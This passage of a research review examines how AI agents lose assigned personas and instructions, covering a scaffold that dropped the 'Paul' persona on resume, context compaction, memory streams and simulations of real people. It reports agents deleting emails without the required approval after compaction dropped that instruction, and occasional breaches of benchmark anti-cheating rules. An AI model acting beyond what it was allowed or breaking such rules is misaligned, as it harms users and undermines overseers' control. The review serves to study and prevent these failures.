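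$$\left(F_{\text{persona, tools}} - F_{\text{plain, tools}}\right) - \left(F_{\text{persona, chat}} - F_{\text{plain, chat}}\right)$$

In an invented example, the persona raises agreement from 45% to 60% in chat but only from 46% to 48% with tools. The difference between the two effects is 2 − 15 = −13 percentage points, which would mean that using tools removed most of the persona's effect. To find out whether training with tools causes this loss, a developer could make the same comparison between versions of a model saved before and after that training.

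## An agent that stopped speaking as its assigned persona

Unlike the models in ContextEcho, the personal agent Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had an assigned persona. It stopped speaking as that persona in February 2026. When its user greeted it on Discord, a chat app, the agent denied that it could message the user there and referred to Paul as someone else. The cause was the scaffold, which supplied the persona description when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that routine automated messages had gradually displaced the persona.

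### The scheduled check-ins

Paul ran on a customized version of OpenClaw, a scaffold for always-on assistants that talk to their users through chat apps. To let the agent notice things when nobody is writing to it, OpenClaw wakes it with a scheduled message, every 30 minutes or every hour by default, with instructions to read a checklist and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. These check-ins normally go into the same conversation as the user's own messages. After a day without human contact, the conversation can contain 24 to 48 new exchanges unrelated to the agent's identity.

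The incident followed a series of such check-ins. The user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and the agent spoke as Paul again in its next reply. It looked as though the agent had fallen into a routine and the user's objection had interrupted it.

To test this, Fraile Navarro rebuilt the session with the same model, the original check-in message, the tool outputs and the Discord formatting. One version replayed the recovered conversation word for word. As long as the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, the agent never failed in 46 tests. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

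$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 6.3% for *n* = 46. Repetition alone therefore could not explain a reliable breakdown, though 46 tests are too few to show that an agent would get through thousands of messages without one.

### What the scaffold left out

The explanation was in the scaffold's source code. OpenClaw can run an agent through Claude Code and add its own instructions to Claude Code's system prompt. Paul's scaffold added these instructions when it started a session but not when it resumed one, and Claude Code did not save them from one command to the next.

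Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording the requests sent to the model. In a two-turn session, the system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters contained the persona, the instructions for check-ins and the information about the chat channel. The loss of the channel information explains why the agent thought it couldn't use Discord. All 21 messages of the conversation history were still there.

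This fault allowed a useful experiment because it removed the persona description without changing the history. Each session began with the persona in place and ran through 1, 3, 7 or 15 check-ins before a human greeted the agent. A session failed if the agent answered the human with the check-in code, did not recognize the chat channel, or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions in which the scaffold supplied the persona on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 in which it supplied the persona only on the first turn.

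| Check-ins before the greeting | Sessions with any failure | Identity failures | Replies with only the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The identity figure for a single check-in is probably too high. The ten sessions had eight identity failures and five bare codes, so at least three replies counted as both, even though a bare code doesn't show who is speaking. A second coder, who did not know which sessions had the persona, mostly agreed with the judge model on these labels, so the problem seems to be a loose definition more than careless scoring. All ten sessions failed in some way, so the overall result doesn't depend on this figure.

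The agent failed in different ways depending on the number of check-ins. After one check-in, it often ignored the person and sent the code. After 15, it always wrote a proper reply, typically explaining that the message was for Paul.

### A switch that works in both directions

If check-ins gradually weakened the persona, more of them should cause more failures. The table alone can't be used to test this, because every session failed after a single check-in, so the rate couldn't rise. Restoring the persona gives better evidence. When the scaffold restored it on the turn with the greeting, all 10 sessions worked normally. Another 10 sessions also worked normally when the restored prompt no longer mentioned Discord explicitly, so the agent wasn't simply copying the answer to the channel question from its instructions. In five more sessions, the scaffold supplied the persona, dropped it for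 a turn and supplied it again. In all five, the agent treated Paul as a third person on the turn without the persona and spoke as Paul on the next turn.

Gradual drift would not disappear in one turn. The Paul persona was lost through a sudden change in the model's input, whereas the fictional characters declined slowly while their descriptions stayed in the prompt. Both problems can still occur together. These sessions were short, with check-ins in quick succession rather than over days, and the scoring would not have detected Paul slowly becoming blander.

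The agent didn't always fail visibly after losing the persona description. In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the check-ins with a human conversation that included many details about Paul, then removed the description. The agent never treated Paul as someone else.

It is unclear what protected these sessions. Unlike a check-in, the conversation had a human author and was about Paul, and either difference might have mattered. The greeting also came on the first turn without the persona, so nobody knows how many more turns Paul would have lasted. And the researchers had not yet started asking the agent directly who it was, which later revealed failures that ordinary conversation did not.

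### Knowing about a persona and speaking as it

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between represented and enacted identity. A persona is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if the model's "I" refers to it. After the scaffold dropped the description, Paul was still represented in 21 messages and the agent could talk about him, but it no longer spoke as him.

Tests of what an emulation knows about Hanna Okkonen can't establish that it is still emulating her. A model with her papers, opinions and earlier notes in its context might summarize them well as the default assistant, just as a biographer can know a person's life in detail without confusing it with their own.

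When asked directly, the failed agents usually said they were Claude. Fraile Navarro interprets this as a return to the identity the model learned in training, in line with Lu and colleagues' work on the default assistant. A simpler possibility is that the agents were playing the role in the only system prompt they had left. The remaining 27,478 characters were Claude Code's standard instructions, which Anthropic advises developers to replace entirely if an agent should have a different identity. Repeating the experiment with an empty system prompt would help separate the two explanations.

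The distinction affects what an emulated researcher would turn into. If an agent that loses the Okkonen persona reverts to its trained default, it becomes a general assistant under any scaffold. If it follows the remaining prompt instead, it becomes whatever that prompt describes, which in many current scaffolds is a software engineer.

### Recoveries that weren't

In the original incident, one objection from the user seemed to get the agent to speak as Paul again. In the experiments, the same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions (35%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 51%). More often, the agent took the objection to be part of someone else's conversation. One agent wrote that this was "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul" and therefore not its concern.

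Even the apparent recoveries were mostly superficial. In further sessions, Fraile Navarro waited until the agent was chatting normally again before asking, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona on every turn. Of the other 17 recovered agents, 13 said they were Claude and did not accept that they were Paul, and four said they were Claude and that Paul was a label, such as the name of the bot.

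These counts come from a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after seeing the replies. No agent in either group simply said it was Paul. The controls typically gave Paul as their name and mentioned Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, and the original categories did not make clear whether such a reply counted as Paul. Depending on which of three models did the coding, between 6 and 17 of the 17 controls were counted as Paul. The revised scheme considers only which identity the agent claims as its own, and all three coders then classified every reply the same way. Under the original scheme, the judge chosen in advance had counted 15 of the 17 controls as Paul and none of the 18 agents in the other group. The two groups differed under that scheme for every coder, so the revision did not produce the difference.

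The loss of the persona can go unnoticed from the start if the user doesn't greet the agent by name. In earlier greetings, the user had called the agent Paul, which exposed the change because the agent denied being Paul. When the user's message left out the name, none of the 10 agents without the persona showed any confusion about identity, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked.

The scaffold hid more of the evidence. OpenClaw removes the check-in code from the start or end of a message and drops the message if nothing is left. Of the 37 failed replies, 9 would never have reached the user. Another 19 would have arrived as odd but fluent messages, without the code that was the clearest sign of a technical fault.

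### Runs that resume many times

An emulated researcher could easily run into the same fault, because a scaffold might wake it on a schedule, restart it after a crash, or resume it when a long experiment finishes. The risk depends more on how often the session resumes than on how many steps it contains. An emulation that takes a thousand steps within one turn would probably keep its system prompt throughout, but one that wakes every half hour to check a training job could lose it the second time it wakes.

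Such a run would also contain little of the human conversation that seemed to protect Paul. Most of its context would be tool output and status checks, which are more like the check-ins that preceded the failures. If the content of the conversation helped, rather than the presence of a human, an emulation might protect itself by writing notes full of Okkonen's opinions and plans, but nobody has tried this.

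Losing the persona description could damage the research more than the conversation. Paul's missing text included working instructions as well as his character, and a description of Okkonen would also contain her methods. Without it, the model would still have her project files and could continue competently, but in its own way. Fraile Navarro gave the agents no substantial work, so how much their decisions would change is unknown.

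An intermittent fault would be especially hard to trace. Suppose the scaffold omits Okkonen's description only when it recovers from a crash, then supplies it again at the next scheduled waking. Judging by the five sessions in which Paul returned immediately, the model would speak as Okkonen again. But the history would contain several hours of the default assistant's research, and Okkonen would have good reason to think it was her own.

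A quick check would be to ask the emulation who it is, preferably in a copy of the session and without using Okkonen's name. Its answer should be compared with one from the start of the run, because models playing a researcher often call themselves an AI anyway. A more reliable check is to record the system prompt of every request and raise an alarm if Okkonen's description is missing. The visible transcript is not enough for this. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* recommends logging the raw requests to see everything the model received, and Fraile Navarro confirmed Paul's fault the same way.

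### Repairs to the software

These experiments all used one model, one persona and one scaffold, in groups of 5 to 20 sessions, so the failure rates may not apply to other setups. The software fault has affected agents other than Paul. Three months after the incident, another OpenClaw user reported that resumed sessions were running as generic Claude, and developers have reported similar losses in other scaffolds. Anthropic notes that resuming a Claude Code session restores the conversation but not every setting from the original launch.

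OpenClaw fixed the problem by supplying the persona on every turn by default, but kept the old behavior as an option. Some risk remained for developers connecting other agents to it. In June 2026, OpenClaw's *CLI backends* still included a sample configuration that sent the system prompt only on the first turn, which is safe only if the connected program stores the prompt. According to the November version of *CLI backends*, Claude agents now run on OpenClaw's system prompt instead of Claude Code's standard one, apart from a short line identifying the software. This change also removes most of the competing identity.

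As a different safeguard, Claude Code now records the system prompt on the first request by default and reuses it when the session resumes, even if the scaffold doesn't send it again. But Anthropic specifies that the recording lasts only until the next compaction. After that, Claude Code uses the custom instructions from the latest launch, if any.

Today, a scaffold with Paul's fault would therefore keep Okkonen's description through the first resumption, and perhaps the next twenty, so a laboratory that tested a few restarts would find nothing wrong. The scaffold would lose the description at the first compaction after a faulty resumption, when a summary would also replace most of the conversation in which she had been speaking.

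## What is lost when an agent summarizes its own context

Compaction may weaken a persona even when the scaffold includes the persona's description in every request. The summary usually preserves the goal and the state of the work, but instructions about how to do the work are lost much more often. Those instructions are the closest thing to a researcher's habits that anyone has measured. No study found so far compares a simulated person before and after compaction, so the danger to the persona is an inference from how compaction affects rules, facts and instructions.

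### One compaction, step by step

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, set out the procedure formally. Once the context *h<sub>t</sub>* reaches a fixed length, the scaffold appends a summarizing instruction and the model writes a summary *m<sub>t</sub>*. The scaffold then assembles a much shorter context:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I,\ m_t,\ a_{t-k},\ o_{t-k},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1},\ o_{t-1})$$

Here *I* is the system prompt and the task instruction, and *a* and *o* are the model's actions and their results. The scaffold copies *I* and the last *k* steps word for word and replaces the rest of the history with the summary. Jiang and colleagues used *k* = 1 in their experiments.

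Some scaffolds copy even less into the new context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode starts its new context with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request survives only if the summary repeats it. If a laboratory described Okkonen in the first message instead of the system prompt, it would depend on the summary to preserve her description.

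When the context fills up again, the model summarizes the previous summary along with the steps since then. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all work this way. Agents often keep the full history in storage, but summarizing it afresh for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens, each request would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

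### What the summarizing prompts request

The OpenCode prompt that Salle and colleagues published lists six things to include:

- what the agent has done
- what it is working on
- which files it is modifying
- what it needs to do next
- user requests, constraints or preferences that should persist
- important technical decisions and the reasons for them

The instruction in *RECAP* covers current progress, key observations and possible next steps. Neither it nor the prompt for Claude Code's summaries covers tone or habits of thought. The reasons for decisions come closest. They might show that Okkonen rejected a benchmark because all its inputs were long, but probably not that she always looks for that kind of flaw.

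The first line of the OpenCode prompt, "You are a helpful AI assistant tasked with summarizing conversations," may do more harm than the omissions. An emulation that follows it will describe Okkonen's work in the default assistant's voice and then continue from that description. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier replies help keep it in character. If so, replacing hundreds of replies in her voice with a page in the assistant's could speed up reversion, though nobody has tested this.

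### Steady scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks of long tasks: replicating machine learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding command-line programs (ProgramBench) and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). The table shows the two OpenAI models' PaperBench scores under five ways of compacting context.

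| Strategy | What the scaffold does | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | Has the model summarize its own context | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Pruning | Also deletes old tool outputs | Similar | Similar |
| Saved history | Also writes the full history to a file | Similar | 0.24 |
| Reasoning removed | Deletes older reasoning before the summary | 0.43 | Similar |
| Smaller summarizer | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

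No strategy beat self-summary on any benchmark, and Opus 4.6 did about equally well on PaperBench with all five strategies. The scores come from three papers with two runs each, so they could hide small effects. But GPT-5.4 lost more than a quarter of its score when the summarizer did not have access to the model's older reasoning. Saving the full history to a file did not help, so a stored record of Okkonen's earlier work might not help an emulation much after compaction.

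ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first user message, so after compaction the agent keeps a rule only if each summary restates it. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

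Agents did not clearly cheat more when a rule was missing from the summary. In runs that had been clean up to the first compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the missing rules and 0.3% of the rules still in the summary before the next compaction, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent can behave well without a rule if it would have behaved that way anyway. Okkonen's habits are different because the laboratory wants them specifically where the default assistant would do something else.

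### Ten compactions in a row

Suppose that every detail survives each compaction independently with probability 2/3, roughly the rate for the first compaction in ProgramBench. The share left after ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.017$$

or under 2%. The observed share was about 36%. Going from 69% after the first compaction to 36% after the tenth requires an average survival rate of about 93% at each of the nine compactions in between. What gets into the first summary therefore tends to stay in later ones. One plausible reason is that a rule stands out more in a page of summary than in 160,000 tokens of work.

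The average also mixes very different models, which could produce the same pattern. If half the runs kept every rule and the other half kept a third of their remaining rules at each compaction, two thirds of all rules would survive the first compaction and half would survive the tenth, even though the chance of losing a rule never changed in any run. The mix of models also changes in later compactions. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later averages come mostly from the models that drop the most rules.

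In another experiment, the first compaction lost the least information. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. After one, two and three compactions, the model could still recall 91%, 62% and 46% of them. If each compaction had preserved 91% of the remaining decisions, 75% would have been left after three. The loss was probably faster because each round compressed the original conversation further, from 9 times to 31 times. A laboratory would have to measure the rate of loss for its own model and scaffold, over as many compactions as it expects in the run.

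Zahn and Chana also report that after the model forgot a decision, it kept working with full confidence and used a reasonable default instead. Losing Okkonen's habits might look similar.

Repeated compaction has no way to bring lost details back. Tirmazi and colleagues argue that each compaction works from the output of the last and can only discard more, although their theorems cover a single compaction and they leave repeated compaction as an open problem. The basic point follows from a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If *X* is a detail from the original conversation and *C<sub>n</sub>* is the context after the *n*th compaction, then

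$$\mathrm{MI}(X; C_{n+1}) \le \mathrm{MI}(X; C_n)$$

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds as long as nothing outside the context supplies *X* again. A user who repeats a correction or a file that records it can restore the detail, but the model's own further writing can't.

The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and said that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A preference of Okkonen's that first matters at step 900 is at similar risk, because nothing in particular marks it as worth including in a summary written at step 300.

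### Instructions about how to work

In 44 real conversations between users and Claude Code, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that still applied when a compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch and 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases. A second judge model found more loss overall but the same contrast.

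Salle and colleagues' explanation is that a summarizer keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing how the user wanted it done. The agent can also recover much of a specification by reading its own code, but an instruction to work in a certain order may exist only in the conversation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted standing instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and only 17% survived on average. Results varied widely by method. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Most of the instructions had nothing to do with the surrounding text, which may be why so many more survived in the Claude Code sessions. Even so, no method kept more than 28.6% of the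 constraints that occurred naturally in another set of coding sessions.

Wang and colleagues sorted the instructions into five types. Every method was worst at keeping process instructions, which govern how the model reaches an answer. Preferences between equally valid answers were often kept best, but the open-weight models never kept more than 36% of them. If a persona's parts behave like these instructions, Okkonen's ways of reasoning would disappear before her tastes.

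One of their experiments shows that losing an instruction can change what an agent does. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. It deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13, but not to zero.

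### Facts and tentative findings

An emulated researcher also needs to retain its results. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked about 20 of the facts. Claude answered 40% correctly and, reassuringly, said it no longer had the information for the other 60%. The compression was extreme, at nearly 37 times, and the true loss was probably greater than 60%. If 40% of all the facts had survived, the summary would have had to hold 800 numerical values, which at four characters each would not fit.

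Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, compressed its history partway through to about a tenth of its length, and had the agent finish the task. Across twelve summarizing models, success averaged 56.7%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%. Some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent then stopped too early. A summary could similarly turn Okkonen's "probably breaks on short inputs" into an established flaw, and the emulation would lose some of her caution as well as the accurate fact.

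The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the agent's work was stored. When compaction came later in a coding task, success rose from 64% to 86%, since the agent's files already contained most of its progress. In web research, where the evidence was mostly in the context, success fell from 53% to 35%. The test was harsh because the agent had no extra steps to redo lost work. Agents in the study by Salle and colleagues had hours to reread their files, which may be why their scores held up better.

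### What an emulated researcher stands to lose

The table's application of these findings to Okkonen is an inference from studies of rules, facts and instructions. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that seem like a different entity after compaction, but the difference it describes is missing information rather than a measured change of character.

| Part of the emulation | Likely result of compaction |
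|---|---|
| Description in the system prompt | Survives, if the scaffold supplies it again |
| Description in the first message | Depends on the scaffold and the summary |
| Corrections such as "she would never trust that average" | Often lost |
| Replies in her voice | Mostly lost, except for the last few |
| Habits that emerged during the run | Mostly lost, unless someone wrote them down |
| Code, data and saved notes | Survive, but the agent has to reread them |

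The first row assumes a working scaffold, unlike the one that dropped Paul's description whenever a session resumed. The losses in the lower rows matter more for an emulation that relies on a short description and improves through feedback. If Okkonen spends the first day correcting her emulation, it could start the second day with almost none of her corrections.

A separate list would help. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and record any standing instructions, and the scaffold then attached the list to every summary. The list preserved over 90% of the instructions in all three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, their method reads only user messages, and an autonomous run has few of them. To preserve Okkonen's habits, it would also have to read the emulation's own replies and pick out what is characteristic of her, which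 is much harder than recognizing an instruction.

Jiang and colleagues offer a way to measure the loss directly. They compare the model's next outputs given the summary with its next outputs given the full history:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}_t)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

where *π<sub>θ</sub>* gives the probabilities of possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the summary makes no difference. Training a small model to reduce it raised success by 4.6 percentage points in web research and 4.3 in coding, compared with training on task success alone. The measure covers every token the model writes, so it would register a change of voice as well as a change of plan. But Jiang and colleagues tested only task performance, and the full history is a poor standard if the emulation has already reverted. The training would then preserve the assistant that had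 replaced Okkonen.

### Shortened profiles of real people

A short description sometimes does nearly as well as a long one. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and had GPT-4.1-mini predict some of each person's answers from the rest. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random guesses score fairly well.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
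|---|---|
| Full text of the person's other answers | 71.72% |
| Summary of those answers | 68.02% |
| Random guessing | 59.17% |
| The person's own answers two weeks or more earlier | 81.72% |

Simulations given the summary were 3.7 percentage points less accurate than those given the full profile, and kept about 70% of the full profile's advantage over guessing. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations of the same people on new questions. A profile shortened from about 128,000 characters to 13,000, or very roughly from 30,000 tokens to 3,000, performed very similarly to the full one.

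This is weaker evidence for compaction than it seems, because the full profile added little accuracy for a summary to lose. In the study by Peng and colleagues, accuracy was 0.748 with the full profile, 0.746 with demographic information alone and 0.734 with no profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an analysis of the original data in which accuracy was 0.757 with 500 of a person's own answers and 0.765 with demographics alone. The full profile helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation between simulated and real answers from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197.

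The researchers also wrote these summaries to describe a person, whereas a compaction prompt produces a description of a project. The shorter profile, for example, gave personality scores with percentile ranks in place of the 44 questions behind them. A laboratory could write a similar profile of Okkonen before the run starts and keep it in the system prompt, where no later summary can shorten it.

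## Simulated real people with memories

A profile in the system prompt is safe from compaction, but it can't include what happens during a run. Many scaffolds therefore give the agent a memory, which is a store of notes kept outside the context. The software retrieves a few of these notes at a time. Memories written in the persona's own voice can help keep an agent in character for days, but memories from another character can shift it most of the way toward that character, even while its own persona description is still in the prompt.

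Researchers have tested simulations of real people mostly on single answers, and the agents they have tested with growing memories were mostly invented characters. There is therefore little direct evidence on how simulations of real people change as they accumulate memories.

### The memory stream

The usual design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 played 25 characters in a small simulated town for two game days. Each character began as a paragraph about their job and relationships. The scaffold split the paragraph into phrases, stored each one as a memory, and then added another for everything the character did or saw, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

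This list, the memory stream, soon grows too long for the model's context. Whenever a character has to act, the scaffold therefore scores every memory:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six game days. Importance is the model's rating of the memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a breakup). Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The scaffold rescales each score so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then shows the model as many of the top-scoring memories as will fit.

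In an invented example, an emulation of Okkonen is deciding how to test a deception detector and has three memories. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the rescaled value.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An average hides the inputs on which a method fails" | 200 hours: 0.00 | 8: 1.00 | 0.60: 0.75 | 1.75 |
| "The benchmark finished with an average of 91%" | 1 hour: 1.00 | 4: 0.33 | 0.70: 1.00 | 2.33 |
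| "Restarted the job after a disk error" | 2 hours: 0.99 | 2: 0.00 | 0.30: 0.00 | 0.99 |

If only one memory fits, the model gets the average without Okkonen's reason for distrusting averages. If the scaffold had retrieved her principle an hour ago, the principle would score 2.75 and rank first. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so memories that go unused rank lower over time. A habit that Okkonen needs once a fortnight could stop being retrieved, even though the note is still on disk.

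This design does little to keep the persona stable, because the phrases that describe a character compete for retrieval with later memories. The prompts also include a short summary of the character, but it changes as memories accumulate.

### Reflection

Agents that rely only on raw observations make shallow choices. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus, a simulated student, picked the dormitory neighbor he passed most often. Park, Morris and colleagues therefore added a reflection step, which runs when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The scaffold gives the model its latest 100 memories and prompts it for three general questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model to draw conclusions and cite the evidence for each. One conclusion was that Klaus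 is dedicated to his research. With reflections like this one, he chose Maria, who also does research.

The conclusions go back into the stream, where later reflections can build on them. That could be risky for an emulated researcher. If the emulation spends a day running standard benchmarks, it might conclude that Okkonen relies on standard benchmarks, and then act accordingly.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) describes a simulation built to study such changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters competing for water in a desert. Each character had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, which it could rewrite only while reflecting. A lower reflection threshold made characters reflect more often, which gave their personas more chances to change. Five characters rewrote their profiles within 40 time steps at a threshold of 40, compared with two at 80 and one at 150. The average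 first rewrite came at step 19 for the lowest threshold, 27 for the middle one and 35 for the highest.

At the two lower thresholds, the ruthless characters gained two rules that protected other people, which looks like reversion toward the default assistant. But each threshold had only one run, and showing a model two versions of its profile side by side may itself suggest that it should have changed. Ng and colleagues also measured what the characters wrote about themselves, not whether they behaved differently afterwards.

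### Believable answers with invented details

To find out which parts of the memory mattered, Park, Morris and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the two days, with some kinds of memory switched off. One hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers turned these rankings into ratings much like those used in chess.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
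|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers who had watched the character's life | 22.95 |
| No memories | 21.21 |

Every kind of memory made the characters' answers more believable. However, the characters weren't based on real people, so the test couldn't measure whether their answers were faithful to anyone. All the versions also drew on the same two days of events, so the test doesn't show how a character changes as memories build up.

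The characters rarely invented acquaintances. Of 453 answers about whether they knew another character, six (1.3%) were false. But they did embellish what they knew. Isabella, who worked at the café, knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbor, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. An agent simulating a researcher could similarly claim papers written by a more famous person with the same name. If the agent saved this mistake as a memory, it would later retrieve it as fact.

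Isabella is also an early example of persona drift through memory. While she planned a Valentine's Day party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event. Neither suited her, but she rarely said no, and she eventually described herself as very interested in literature. Park, Morris and colleagues suspect that training had made the model too cooperative. If so, the default assistant's agreeableness changed Isabella by shaping her memories.

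### Simulations of 1,052 Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulates real people, so the simulations can be compared directly with the people they represent. The November 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on race, and their answers averaged 6,491 words per interview. The participants also took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and several experiments, all of which they repeated two weeks later.

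The model then answered 150 of the survey questions as each person. When the researchers gave it the person's survey answers, they left out the ones it had to predict.

| Basis for the answer | Accuracy | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
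| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last row is the participants' retest consistency, which is the right baseline for judging the simulations. People may waver on a question or misread it, so their answers can change after two weeks even if their views haven't. A simulation that answered exactly as the person would on another day would therefore match the original answers about 79.5% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the best prompted simulation scores 72.8 / 79.5 = 91.6%.

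That ratio is easy to misread, however, because retest consistency isn't a ceiling. Suppose that on any given day a person says yes to a question with probability *p*. The chance that two of their answers agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

while a model that always gives their likelier answer is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. An agreement of 79.5% corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.88, so such a model would be right 88% of the time and score 111% of retest. A score of 91.6% doesn't mean that the simulation has captured 91.6% of the person.

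The ratio is also high without any knowledge of the individual, since giving everyone the most common answer already yields 75%. The best prompted simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between that baseline and retest, or 67%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 87.7% of retest for *Twin-2K-500*, which overstates how well the simulation captures individuals for the same reason.

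A better sign that a simulation has captured an individual is that it resembles that person more than it resembles a generic respondent. Park, Zou and colleagues tested this on 200 participants, using the model's answers when it had no information about anyone as the generic respondent. Simulations built from demographics matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's only 61%. Those built from interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73%. The interview and survey simulations therefore had some individuality to lose, unlike the weakest emulations of AI researchers in the study by Gu and colleagues.

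The simulations also lost little accuracy when given less than the full two-hour interview. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered it to 68.7%, in line with the earlier results for shortened profiles.

### Opinions and choices

The simulations did much worse at predicting people's choices in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so individual behavior was somewhat stable.

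The simulated players chose too rationally, and better information about the person didn't correct this. Park, Zou and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal someone's values but not how they act on them under particular incentives. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on other participants' answers raised survey accuracy to 75.2% and cut the error in the games to 0.24, but the error in the games fell because the model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

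This is discouraging for efforts to emulate researchers, who have to make decisions such as when to abandon an experiment. A two-hour interview with Okkonen might produce an emulation that states her opinions accurately but makes the choices of a generic, sensible person. Records of her decisions would probably help more than the interview.

None of these results shows how long a simulation stays faithful to the person. Each prompt contained the person's material and at most four questions, and the next started afresh, so no long history built up that could weaken the persona. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes the same objection to an earlier version of the study, whose figure of 85% of retest is still cited.

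### Swapping memories between agents

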